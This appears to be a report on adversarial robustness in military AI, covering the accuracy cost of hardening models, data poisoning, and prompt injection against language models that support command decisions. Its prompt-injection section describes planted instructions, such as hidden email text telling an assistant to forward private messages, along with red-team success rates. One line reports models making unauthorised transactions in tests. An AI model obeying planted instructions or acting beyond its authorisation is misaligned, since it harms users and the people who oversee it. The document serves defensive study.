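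Raff and colleagues support their advice with a calculation like the one for the break-even attack rate. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that attacks on the hardened model have no effect. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, the hardened model has to be more than 94.05% accurate to be the better choice, and few hardened models lose less than one percentage point of accuracy.

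That figure assumes that a mistake under attack costs no more than any other mistake. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that it can cost far more, and in war this seems likely, because the enemy chooses when to cause it. Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *L* the accuracy lost to hardening, *q* the share of inputs under attack, and *k* the cost of a mistake under attack relative to an ordinary one. Hardening breaks even when

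*kq*(*A* − *L*) = (1 − *q*)*L*

With *k* = 1, this gives the 94.05%. With *k* = 10, the hardened model can lose 8.7 points of accuracy and still break even, at about 86.3%. So even if only one input in a hundred is an attack, hardening may be worthwhile when successful attacks do enough harm.

The exceptions that Raff and colleagues make also cover much of what armies do. They conclude from their case studies that robust models help most after a data theft, or when outsiders can obtain the product and take it apart. Anyone could buy the antivirus program that Hoffman described, so they thought hardening was one of the few workable remedies for it. An army is in the same position when its drone crashes intact in enemy territory. Raff and colleagues also single out governments as at special risk, because their adversaries are states with the resources to try many methods of attack at once.

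Raff and colleagues' argument holds up better for the systems around the model. A headquarters that compares drone video with radar and has analysts check the results is following their advice, and it can tolerate a fairly weak model. Other measures they suggest would not work against a military enemy. They propose making customers register before using a model, but an enemy can fool the model by painting a truck, which requires no access to it. They also propose retraining every three months, but an enemy can repaint a truck faster than that.

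### How much robustness is attainable?

No known classifier withstands every small change to its input. The network with 71% robust accuracy in Salvatore and colleagues' study still failed on nearly three in ten pictures, even though they were tiny images of everyday things and people often could not see the changes. Outdoor conditions make such precise attacks much harder, but they do not protect a model against a decoy that would also fool a person.

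A port or headquarters can resist deception considerably better than its models can. With several sensors, a record of past movement and enough staff, it can aim to make most deceptions either set off an alarm or slow the enemy down. This should be possible today, though nobody has shown in a live trial how often it would succeed, and the staff will have to put up with false alarms.

A cheap attack drone has far less to fall back on. It may carry one camera and a small processor, and jamming can cut it off from its operator just as it begins its final approach. A second sensor would add weight and cost to a drone that is used only once. The drone can still compare one video frame with the next, but otherwise it depends on its perception model, so the case for hardening the model is strongest for these drones.

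## How much ordinary accuracy does robustness cost?

Hardening a drone's perception model makes it more difficult to fool but usually lowers its accuracy on unaltered inputs. In published tests, the loss ranges from almost nothing to more than 20 percentage points, depending on the task, the attack and how much the developer spends on training.

### Adversarial training

The main way to harden a model is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model throughout its training so that it learns to resist. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed the goal in one formula:

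minimum over *θ* of the average of [ maximum over *δ* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

*θ* is the model's internal numbers, and *x*, *y* and *δ* are the picture, its correct class and the attacker's change, as before. The loss *L* grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct class. The maximum is the worst loss an attacker can cause on one picture, and the developer looks for the values of *θ* that keep this worst loss low on average. Ordinary training minimises the average loss with *δ* fixed at zero.

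In practice the developer works in a loop:

1. Take a small batch of training pictures and attack each one, using the gradient to raise the loss as far as the limit allows.
2. Adjust the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the loss on the attacked pictures.
3. Move to the next batch and attack the adjusted model afresh, because changes that fooled the earlier version may no longer work.

The attack used in training has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network against an attack that took one big step instead of several small ones, it learned to handle that attack but had no resistance to the stronger version. Network size also mattered. Small networks that could learn the task from ordinary pictures ended up giving the same answer to every picture when trained against strong attacks.

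The researchers also used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as trucks, ships and horses. After ordinary training, their large network classified 95.2% of unaltered pictures correctly. Adversarial training lowered this to 87.3%, but the network still classified 45.8% of the pictures correctly under the strongest attack they tried.

### A task in which the loss is unavoidable

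Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that, for some tasks, no training method can make a model robust without losing some ordinary accuracy. They invented a task in which every item belongs to class +1 or class −1 and has two kinds of feature. One feature is reliable and matches the class with probability *p*, say 95%. The many others are weak, each almost pure noise with an average that leans very slightly towards the right class.

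Suppose there are 10,000 independent weak features, each leaning toward the correct class by 0.03 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A single feature is nearly useless. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it points to the correct class more than 99% of the time. A developer who wants the highest clean accuracy will end up with a classifier that relies on these weak features.

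An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 0.06 hardly affects the reliable feature, which is either +1 or −1. But the attacker can make each weak feature lean 0.03 the wrong way, and the average of the weak features then points to the wrong class more than 99% of the time.

The theorem puts a limit on every possible classifier for this task. If its clean accuracy is 1 − *d*, its robust accuracy is at most

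*d* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.95 and *d* = 1%, the limit is 19%.

Out of 10,000 items, the reliable feature is wrong on 500. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes at most 100 mistakes, so on at least 400 of those 500 items, or 80%, it must follow the weak features instead of the reliable one. The attacker then flips the weak features on the other 9,500 items, which now look just like items with a misleading reliable feature. The classifier again follows the weak features at least 80% of the time, but they are now wrong, so it gets at most 1,900 of the 10,000 right.

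A classifier that uses only the reliable feature scores 95% with or without the attack. Its clean accuracy is 4 points lower than the 99% classifier's, but its robust accuracy is at least 76 points higher. By the break-even formula, it is the better choice once the enemy attacks more than 5% of the time.

More data would not change any of this, because the conflict lies in the task itself. The proof assumes that no feature is both perfectly reliable and hard to change, and that the attacker can flip all the weak ones. It does not show that real tasks meet these conditions. A designer can sometimes avoid the first condition by adding a sensor. Reifschneider's system, for example, measured how fast a boat was approaching a port, and paint cannot alter that speed.

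Tsipras and colleagues also found that hardened models relied more on the parts of a picture that people would consider important, which could make their mistakes easier for an operator to understand. Hardening could even raise clean accuracy when training examples were scarce, because the attacked pictures served as extra training data. This effect was clearest for handwritten digits and weaker for photographs, and it reversed as the researchers added examples. An army with only a few pictures of a rare missile launcher might therefore lose less accuracy than the usual benchmarks suggest, but results on handwritten digits are weak evidence for this.

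### The loss across 186 hardened models

Papers on hardened models seldom report how accurate an ordinary model would have been. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) provides this comparison for all 186 hardened models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every model against the same set of strong attacks. The figures below are averages, with accuracies in percentages and losses in percentage points.

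| Test | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Loss against best ordinary model | Loss against ordinary model of matching design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, limit on total change | 20 | 91.8 | 76.4 | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10, limit on each colour value | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| ImageNet | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 17.9 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 | 29.5 | 17.5 |

The best ordinary models often have newer designs, so comparing hardened models with them overstates the accuracy lost to hardening alone. The last column isolates the effect of hardening better, but for 94 models Bunzel could not find an ordinary model of the same design and used a related one. With exact matches only, the average losses range from 4.0 to 14.0 points. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, every match is exact, but Bunzel used ordinary models' scores from the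 original training recipes, not improved later ones, so the loss there may be larger than 8.5 points.

Some of the paper's captions contradict its tables. According to one caption, no hardened CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, which cannot be right because their average is 87.5%.

Robustness seems to reduce ordinary accuracy more when a model has to make finer distinctions. CIFAR-100 images are the same size as CIFAR-10 images and are tested with the same attack limit, but they fall into 100 classes instead of ten, and the average loss of accuracy is more than twice as large. A detector that only has to separate vehicles from fields might therefore lose less accuracy than one that has to distinguish a dozen kinds of vehicle.

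The CIFAR-10 model most robust to attacks with a limited change to each colour value is 93.6% accurate on clean images and 75.3% accurate on attacked ones. The best ordinary model is 99.5% accurate on clean images, and ordinary models usually score close to zero under such attacks. If this one scores zero, hardening loses 5.9 points on clean images and gains 75.3 on attacked ones, so the two models have equal overall accuracy when about 7% of images are attacked (5.9/81.2). The same calculation gives a break-even attack rate of 16% for the most robust ImageNet model and 32% for the most robust CIFAR-100 model.

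### Can developers shrink the loss?

The loss of ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 has shrunk since 2017. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 93.7% accuracy on clean pictures and 73.7% under attack, about 6 and 28 points better than the hardened network of 2017. The improvement came from larger networks, far more training pictures and better training settings.

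Further gains this way will be harder. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off at about 90% robust accuracy. Reaching that level would take roughly 10^30 operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end AI chips of the time.

People would not score 100% either. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that the best model got wrong. Assuming people would get every other picture right, their average score would be about 90%. In 727 of the pictures, the attack had made the original subject unclear or replaced it with a different one. Excluding those pictures raises the model's robust accuracy to 79.5%, so the benchmark accounts for some of the apparent weakness.

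The best evidence that scale can nearly remove the loss comes from CLIP models. Earlier researchers hardened finished CLIP models with brief extra training. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, instead used adversarial training from the start, on images from across the web. On ImageNet their model had 74.8% clean and 60.0% robust accuracy, compared with 76.6% and 0% for an ordinary CLIP model. At those rates, the hardened model breaks even when about 3% of images are attacked. The comparison makes hardening look somewhat better than it is, because the hardened model was larger and was trained on a different, larger dataset. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that image models hardened on web-scale data kept strong general performance.

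The same hardened model did badly on EuroSAT, a standard collection of satellite pictures. Its clean accuracy was 37.8%, compared with 61.4% for the ordinary model, and its robust accuracy was only 5.0%. The break-even rate here is about 83%, so hardening would be a mistake unless the enemy attacked more often than that. The other hardened CLIP models in the study scored even lower on clean EuroSAT pictures, which suggests that hardening was at least partly to blame. Yet on a collection of aircraft types, the hardened model beat the ordinary one even on clean pictures, by 40.3% to 33.3%. None of the models was trained specifically for these tasks, as a military model would be. Still, a buyer who looked only at the ImageNet scores would have no warning of the poor results on satellite pictures.

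Methods that need less computation have improved more slowly. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) hardened an already trained CLIP model using web pictures. It averaged 55.8% clean accuracy and 38.4% robust accuracy against changes only an eighth as large as the usual CIFAR-10 limit. On a small network, the new training method in *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) beat the strongest recent rival on CIFAR-10 by half a point in clean accuracy and nine tenths of a point in robust accuracy. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) proposes another way to reduce the loss of clean accuracy, but still calls hardening without that loss "a critical open problem".

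Scale without adversarial training is a less dependable way to improve robustness. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli (2025) tested 36 vision models against attacks such as masks, noise and changes of style. Ten times as much training data reduced the attacks' success rate by 3.2% on average, and a model ten times as large reduced it by 13.4%. Some models trained on smaller, carefully chosen datasets did better than others trained on much more data. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), a medium-sized model was generally harder to fool than a smaller or a larger one from the same family.

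Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, measured how much computation it takes to harden text classifiers of different sizes so that attacks succeed less than 10% of the time. The computation grew as model size to the power 0.60, so a model ten times as large needed about four times as much. This is good news for developers of large models, because the computation needed for ordinary training grows faster. But Canale also notes that the study that supplied the data found that attacks improve faster with computing power than adversarial training does.

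### Why the 7% does not carry over to war

The 7% figure applies to tiny pixel changes made by an attacker who knows everything about the model. An enemy who paints vehicles can make much larger changes but has far less control over the image the model receives. Ordinary models may therefore score well above zero in the field, which would reduce the gain from hardening. If an ordinary model kept 60% accuracy against painted vehicles and a hardened one had 75%, the gain would be 15 points instead of 75. With the same loss of 5.9 points, the break-even rate would be 28%.

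The gain from hardening could also vanish, because resistance to one kind of attack often fails against another. Mądry and colleagues' hardened network for handwritten digits resisted changes up to the limit used in training, but its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond that limit. Some resistance did carry over, as the network kept good accuracy when attacks were limited instead by the total change to a picture. In Zimmerli's tests, adversarial training made a common type of network more resistant to changes of structure but not to changes of colour. Stripes on a truck are largely a change of colour, and if hardening does nothing against them, the army loses clean accuracy for no benefit, whatever the attack rate.

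A developer can train against several kinds of attack together by using whichever attack most harms the model's performance on each example. But the enemy needs only one attack that works. Suppose a detector finds 70% of a set of vehicles when they are disguised with stripes, and 70% when they are disguised with netting. If an enemy chooses the better disguise for each vehicle, the detector still finds 70% if it missed the same vehicles both times, but only 40% if it missed entirely different ones. Testing each disguise separately would give the same 70% scores in both cases.

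Other features of war lower the break-even rate. If a mistake under attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, for example, the rate falls from 7% to about 0.8%. Depending on the disguise and the stakes, hardening might be worthwhile even against an enemy who rarely attacks, or not worthwhile at all. To find out, an army would have to test both its ordinary and its hardened detector against the disguises it expects, and the leaderboards do not include such tests.

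### Computing, data and time

Each step of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary step, according to Bartoldson and colleagues, because the developer usually makes ten rounds of changes to every picture first. For CLIP, Wang, Xie and colleagues put the increase in computation at five to ten times, and their largest model took about a week to train on a big cluster of Google's AI chips. *Generalist++* (2025) notes that the computation required has limited the use of adversarial training on large collections of pictures. Its own ImageNet tests used three rounds of changes instead of ten to save computation.

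Hardened models also need more data. The best model in Bartoldson and colleagues' study trained on 300 million artificial pictures, while CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures. The artificial pictures' quality mattered as well as their number. A program that generates realistic pictures of an enemy's missile launchers has to learn from real pictures of them, which armed forces lack.

In war, the delay from adversarial training may matter more than the expense. If ordinary retraining on a new pattern of truck paint takes one day, adversarial training on the same computers could take nine, and the trucks might have a different pattern by then. More computers can shorten this, but an army that can't afford them may do better to retrain an ordinary model quickly than to train a robust one slowly.

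Larger networks are easier to make robust, so a drone's small processor adds another constraint. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that a developer could halve a model's size without losing robustness by using only about 10% more computation in training. Developers cannot keep shrinking models indefinitely, however, because the smallest networks in the 2017 experiments failed.

### When either mistake lets an enemy in

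In cyber defence, as in target detection, some hostile inputs are undisguised, so a loss of clean accuracy helps ordinary attackers. Hoffman gives the example of a detector that looks for messages between malicious software on a network and the server that controls it. An attacker can alter the messages to get past the detector. The developer can train the detector on altered messages, but it may then become worse at spotting unaltered ones.

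In an invented example, 1,000 malicious programs reach a network, and 50 of them are disguised to fool the detector. An ordinary detector catches 98% of the plain programs and none of the disguised ones. A hardened detector catches 92% of the plain programs and 80% of the disguised ones.

| Programs that get through | Ordinary detector | Hardened detector |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 19 | 76 |
| Disguised | 50 | 10 |
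| Total | 69 | 86 |

The ordinary detector stops more programs overall, but the hardened one stops more of those whose makers studied the defence. If the disguised programs come mostly from foreign intelligence services and the plain ones from common criminals, a defence ministry could reasonably choose the hardened detector and an online shop the ordinary one.

Government clients may not get to choose the balance between accuracy and robustness. Hoffman points out that a commercial antivirus company may train one system on data from all its clients and tune it against common criminals, which can leave a government client exposed to a more capable attacker. The balance also keeps shifting, because malicious software changes so quickly that defenders may have to retrain models that are already in use, partly on data that attackers produce. An update that improves accuracy can create a new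 weakness.

One remedy is to restrict what the model can learn. A "monotonic" classifier counts only signs that a file is malicious, so an attacker cannot make a file look safer by adding harmless material. It is less accurate overall, but the defender knows which trick it stops and can use other tools against the rest. Hoffman reported in 2021 that Microsoft's antivirus service used three such models alongside other defences. A vehicle detector built on the same principle would count a gun barrel as evidence of a tank but never count leaves as evidence against one, so branches would help the enemy only where they covered the barrel.

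## Does the argument hold for language models that support command decisions?

The argument holds only partly. Developers can measure how well a language model resists instructions hidden in documents, and the scores are improving. But an enemy can also feed the model false information, and the headquarters relying on the model may never find out.

### How language models reach the planning table

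*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials who said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons in the air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February. Officers can question Maven in plain language through a language model, so far Anthropic's Claude, and Al-Monitor (2026) credits this with opening the system to far more users. A former Maven technology chief cited by CSIS said that such models can also process thousands of detections from image software, find patterns in them over time and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions. *AI in Iran* (Forecast International, 2026) disputes the common belief that Claude was the main driver of American targeting, since Claude is one component of a larger system. Bresnick and Probasco name Russia, China and Israel among the countries adopting AI for military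 decisions, and link to reports on a Russian system for front-line decisions, a Chinese one for planning mass air strikes, and an Israeli one called Lavender. Iran has also reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target American bases.

### Mistakes that look like sound judgement

A target detector draws boxes around tanks in a picture. If it draws one around a bush, an officer can often see the mistake at a glance. A language model may turn scouts' reports, intercepted messages, web pages and the detector's output into a paragraph of advice. If the paragraph cites four reports for the conclusion that an enemy brigade has probably moved south, an officer has to read those reports to find out whether the conclusion is wrong.

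The system is meant to save staff that reading. CSIS quotes an interview in which Maven's founding director said that staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Checking every recommendation against its sources would bring back much of that work. *Hands on the Trigger*, a 2026 report by ARI, an American advocacy group, warns that operators can't be relied on to spot a model's confident wrong answers in real time.

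Advice is also harder to score than detection. A detector's answer can be checked against whether the picture contains a tank, but a plan can't be judged reliably by its outcome, because a bad plan can succeed through luck and a good one can fail. Calculating the break-even attack rate requires accuracy figures with and without an attack, and for most command advice nobody has either.

### Corrupting data as a strategy

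Bresnick and Probasco foresee a strategy of corrupting the data that an enemy's AI analyses, which has a precedent in the Vietnam War. American forces used computers to process signals from sensors in the jungles of Laos, hoping to find North Vietnamese supply lines. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the project mildly successful at best and notes that the enemy easily spoofed it.

A poisoned source can now affect an officer who never sees it, because an AI system has already absorbed it and passes on only the conclusion. INSS (2026), an Israeli security think tank, contrasts such poisoning with propaganda, which works only if people read or watch it.

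An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) cites published evidence from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and Britain's AI Security Institute that hostile content has entered the training data of widely used models. According to the article, it is unclear whether the Pentagon has encountered the problem in its own systems. This is better evidence that adversaries have an opportunity to influence models than that they have done harm, because finding such content in training data doesn't show that it changed any model's advice.

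The PLA's published plan includes attacks on data, and *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, argues that the United States should secretly poison its adversaries' training data.

Bresnick and Probasco warn that the strategy could profoundly affect civilian uses of data. One reason is that armies use data that civilians produce. According to the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, Maven draws on data brokers and social media as well as satellites and drones. If commercial location records help an army find its enemy, the enemy has a reason to falsify them, and the false records will also reach any ambulance service or insurer that uses the same supplier. Poisoning the open web could also harm the attacker, whose own models may learn from it.

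International law may offer limited protection against data corruption. Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* considers the rule against coercive intervention in another state's affairs. It finds that whether corrupting data is coercive depends on the outcome the attacker intends, and that whether the data are private or public has little bearing. On this analysis, civilian ownership alone doesn't make corruption a breach of the rule, though other rules may still protect civilian data.

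### Instructions planted in documents

Language models receive both their instructions and the documents they read as text, so a model may follow an instruction in a document as though the user had given it. This is called prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models, gives the example of an email with hidden text telling an AI assistant to forward private messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and may compromise every assistant that summarises it.

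In a headquarters, a planted instruction might make the model leave a report out of a summary. If the model can also send messages or change records, the instruction could make it do that too. Armies can't easily keep such instructions out, because intelligence staff collect what the enemy writes.

### How well do current models resist?

Gray Swan, a security company, tests models on about 1,800 planted instructions from public competitions. Anthropic reported that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, compared with 6.5% against Fable 5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies have improved, but the figures don't rank them reliably because the tests used slightly different sets of attacks and different safeguards, and attacks tend to work best on the models they were designed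 for.

These attacks are also fixed, and Anthropic warns that a model can do well against known attacks but remain vulnerable to new ones, so it reports other tests too. In the coding and computer-control tests below, attackers refined their methods on the test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each, compared with ten in the browsing test. The extra protection is software that looks for planted instructions in incoming text and, for browsing, a second check that can block dangerous actions.

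| Test of Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Successful attempts with extra protection | Scenarios with a success, with extra protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Controlling a computer | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

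The coding figures are high because a precaution against misuse sent requests to a model that was easier to hijack. When a filter flags a request as possible dangerous hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. In the test with the stronger attacker, this happened to about 64% of requests, and every successful attack came through the older model. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, though the filter may have left it the milder ones. A buyer who tested only Fable 5.1 would have missed this weakness.

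Anthropic considers the stronger attacker unrealistic, because real attackers don't know the exact set-up and repeated attempts increase the chance of detection. Both points apply to a military system on a secret network. But an enemy state may be able to practise on the commercial version of the same model for as long as it likes, and Iran's reported use of commercial models suggests that getting access would not be a serious obstacle.

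Planted instructions that rarely work can still be a problem if an enemy plants many of them. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of planted instructions. If each had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an enemy who planted 100 would succeed at least once about 19% of the time, and one who planted 1,000 about 88% of the time. The true figures are probably lower, since a model that resists one planted instruction will often resist similar ones.

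Attackers' success rates also vary with the task. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a coding test, but that when it controlled a computer screen without safeguards, an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Fable 5.1 was more vulnerable when coding and nearly safe when controlling a computer. Neither result is a good guide to how well a model would resist attacks when summarising intelligence reports, which the published tests don't cover.

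The scores may also come from a different model than the one an officer will use. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 in November, and the Pentagon has ordered its suppliers to remove Claude from their military products. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to provide models on classified networks, but CSIS found it unclear which of them, if any, would run in Maven.

The tests measure whether a model obeys an instruction it should ignore. Their most important omission is whether it believes false reports. A false report that a brigade has moved contains no instruction, so a model could score perfectly on the tests and still accept the report.

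### Defences around the model

A headquarters can record where each piece of information came from and show that history with the model's advice. This helps most when several reports repeat a single source. Suppose a social media post claims that a brigade has moved, a news site repeats the post, and an analyst's note summarises the news story. A model may treat these as three separate reports that agree. A record of their origins would show that all three depend on one post, though not whether the post was true.

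The headquarters can then require independent sources before it acts. A radar track and an intercepted radio call confirm a report better than two websites do, because the enemy has to fake the track and the call by different means. A determined enemy may still manage this, and real movements often leave only one trace.

Limiting what the system may do reduces the harm from a successful attack. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues noted in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that developers now advertise systems that act on battlefield data as well as analysing it. A system that can only read and draft can't send an order, even if planted text contains an instruction to do so. Instructing a model to ask permission is a weaker limit. In OpenAI's tests of office tasks, which were difficult but didn't involve planted-instruction attacks, such a policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions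 from 38.0% to 7.4%. Neither kind of limit helps if an officer follows the system's bad advice.

*Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems* (Saltini, 2024) recommends human oversight and the ability to return to manual control when something looks wrong. Returning to manual control will be hard for the units that gain most from AI. According to CSET's *Beyond Targeting*, a 20-person US Army team with Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. If the team has to switch Maven off, it can't do the same amount of work by hand. It could rehearse handling the few most important targets manually, but only if commanders accept in advance that the pace will drop.

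### Two reports of a moved brigade

Suspicion also has drawbacks. Suppose a headquarters believes that an enemy brigade is in the north. On Monday, the enemy plants false messages that the brigade has moved south. On Thursday, the brigade does move south, and a single scout reports it.

A system that accepts uncorroborated reports recommends sending the reserve south both times, which is wrong on Monday and right on Thursday. A system that requires two independent sources resists deception better, but it recommends keeping the reserve in place both times. This is right on Monday, but on Thursday it wrongly leaves the south undefended.

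Suppose 100 such reports arrive over a longer campaign, 80 true and 20 false. The two-source rule rejects 18 of the false reports, but also 24 true ones that nobody else could confirm. The rule is worthwhile only if acting on a false report does more than about 1.3 times (24/18) as much harm as ignoring a true one. If only 5 of the reports were false and the rule rejected the same proportions of true and false reports, the threshold would rise to about 6.3 times. The right amount of suspicion therefore depends on how often the enemy lies, which the headquarters doesn't know. An enemy could also plant some obvious fakes to make the headquarters distrust its own scouts.

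A sensible compromise is to require less evidence for reconnaissance than for moving forces. One unconfirmed report is enough reason to send a drone south, and if the drone finds the brigade, the headquarters has its second source.

### Does the enemy supply the pressure?

A commander who acts on a false picture of the battlefield fights worse, so robustness is part of a planning system's real performance, but it is a much smaller part of the performance people can observe. Photographs of the wreckage reveal when a missile has hit a decoy. But if deception leads a commander to send the reserve against a brigade that was never there, the staff may conclude that the brigade moved on or that the report came too late.

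Slow corruption is even harder to notice. Suppose an enemy alters a few records each week so that its units appear to need longer to refuel than they do. Every record looks plausible, and the system's estimates drift without any single failure for the staff to investigate. Because the owner can't trace the failure to its source, the enemy's success creates little pressure to fix it, and a buyer may well prefer whichever system writes plans fastest and makes them sound most certain.

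Developers are under stronger pressure to make models resist planted instructions, and much of that pressure is civilian. Thieves have reason to attack commercial assistants, competitions reward people for finding new attacks, and companies publish their models' test scores. Armies that buy these models will get some of the benefit. But few commercial customers have reason to test how models handle false reports of troop movements, so armies can't expect the same help there. An army would have to plant such reports in its own exercises, without warning the staff, and count how many end up in the advice given to the commander.

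## Can tests show that a system will withstand an enemy who adapts?

Tests can show that a system withstood the attacks a particular team tried, but not that it will withstand an enemy who studies it afterwards and tries something else. An army that cannot measure robustness may therefore pay for hardening that does nothing.

### What 300 successes prove

Suppose a detector passes 300 trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, the detector would pass 300 independent trials only 4.9% of the time (0.99^300). Testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, *n* trials without a failure support a rate below about 3/*n*, so supporting a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

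The trials have to be independent, and field trials often aren't. If the 300 trials were ten passes on each of 30 flights, and passes on the same flight tended to succeed or fail together because they shared weather and light, the testers would effectively have closer to 30 trials. That would be enough to support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 9.5%.

The calculation also assumes that war will resemble the trials. Suppose the detector always fails in one combination of angle and light that makes up a thousandth of the test conditions. A random sample of 300 trials would miss this combination 74% of the time. The testers' figure of 1% would still be correct for randomly chosen conditions, but an enemy who finds the combination will choose it deliberately.

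Statistics help even less with AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and choose their own tools and sources. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a system of agents that will scan intelligence and give commanders options, and promised to test it rigorously. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 testing practices and concluded that agents weaken the assumptions behind those practices. Testers usually sort similar cases into groups and try one from each. In one of the review's examples, an agent proposes moving a maintenance unit, and also moving the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack begins. Both proposals reassign a unit, so a tester might group them together and try only the first, while an enemy would try to cause the second.

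### Thirteen defences that failed

Computer scientists have a stricter standard, the adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines this as an attack designed after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how the defence works, and limited only by the threat model. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker can design a new attack.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, held 13 published defences to this standard. They chose defences that illustrated different ideas and reported on every one they chose. They got around all 13, even though nearly all of the designers had already tried adaptive attacks of their own.

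One defence was meant to make the gradient useless to an attacker. Its network's output jumped after tiny changes to a picture, so the gradient at one point revealed little about the output a short distance away. The designers reported 50.0% robust accuracy for a version that also used adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of each picture, and robust accuracy fell to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone would have worked better. A buyer who had used the 50% figure in the break-even formula would have paid for almost no protection.

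Another defence looked for attacks by adding random noise to each picture and watching how the model's scores changed. It was supposed to catch 71.4% of attacked pictures. Tramèr and colleagues altered pictures so that the model's scores resembled those for an ordinary picture of a different class, even with noise added. The detector caught none of these pictures and was more likely to flag an unaltered one.

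Designers often reused attacks that had defeated earlier defences, without working out what would defeat their own. Any supplier that tests its own product faces the same temptation, and has less reason than an enemy to keep looking for weaknesses after the first few attacks fail.

AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that need no tuning, helps with this. Croce and Hein published it in 2020. According to *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), they ran it on more than 50 models and in all but one case found lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported, often by more than ten points. RobustBench, the leaderboard used for the comparison of 186 hardened models, is built on AutoAttack.

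But AutoAttack is fixed too, so designers can learn to beat it. Talluri cites a later attack that did more damage than AutoAttack to 16 of 20 defended models. In another benchmark, researchers attacked 16 models in nine ways, each at 20 strengths. When they counted only the most damaging attack, the models did worse than random guessing.

As an alternative to testing, some defences come with a mathematical proof that no change within a stated limit will alter the model's answer. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) points out that these limits are typically smaller than changes people can see, and that the calculations take a lot of computing power. The proof also does not cover changes outside the limit, such as a net thrown over a tank.

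### How hardened Go programs lost again

The board game Go allows a cleaner experiment, because every game has a winner and researchers can measure how much computation each side used. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, plays far better than people. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained solely to beat KataGo. Training it took less than 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, but lost to human amateurs. It exploited KataGo's errors in evaluating stones that form a ring. KataGo rated such a group as safe until the attacker was about to capture it.

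KataGo's developer began to train the program on positions of this kind. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found that the hardened program never lost to the original attacker. They then trained the attacker further against the hardened program, using only 8% as much computation as the defence, and it won 92% of games with a slight variation of the same trick.

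They tried two other defences: training KataGo and its attacker in turn for nine rounds, and building a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. The table shows how often various attackers won. More search before each move makes a program stronger.

| Program | Attacker | Program's search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo before hardening | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
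| Hardened KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained, ring trick | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hardened KataGo, December 2023 | New trick | 512 | 91% |
| Hardened KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained, ring trick | 65,536 | 56% |
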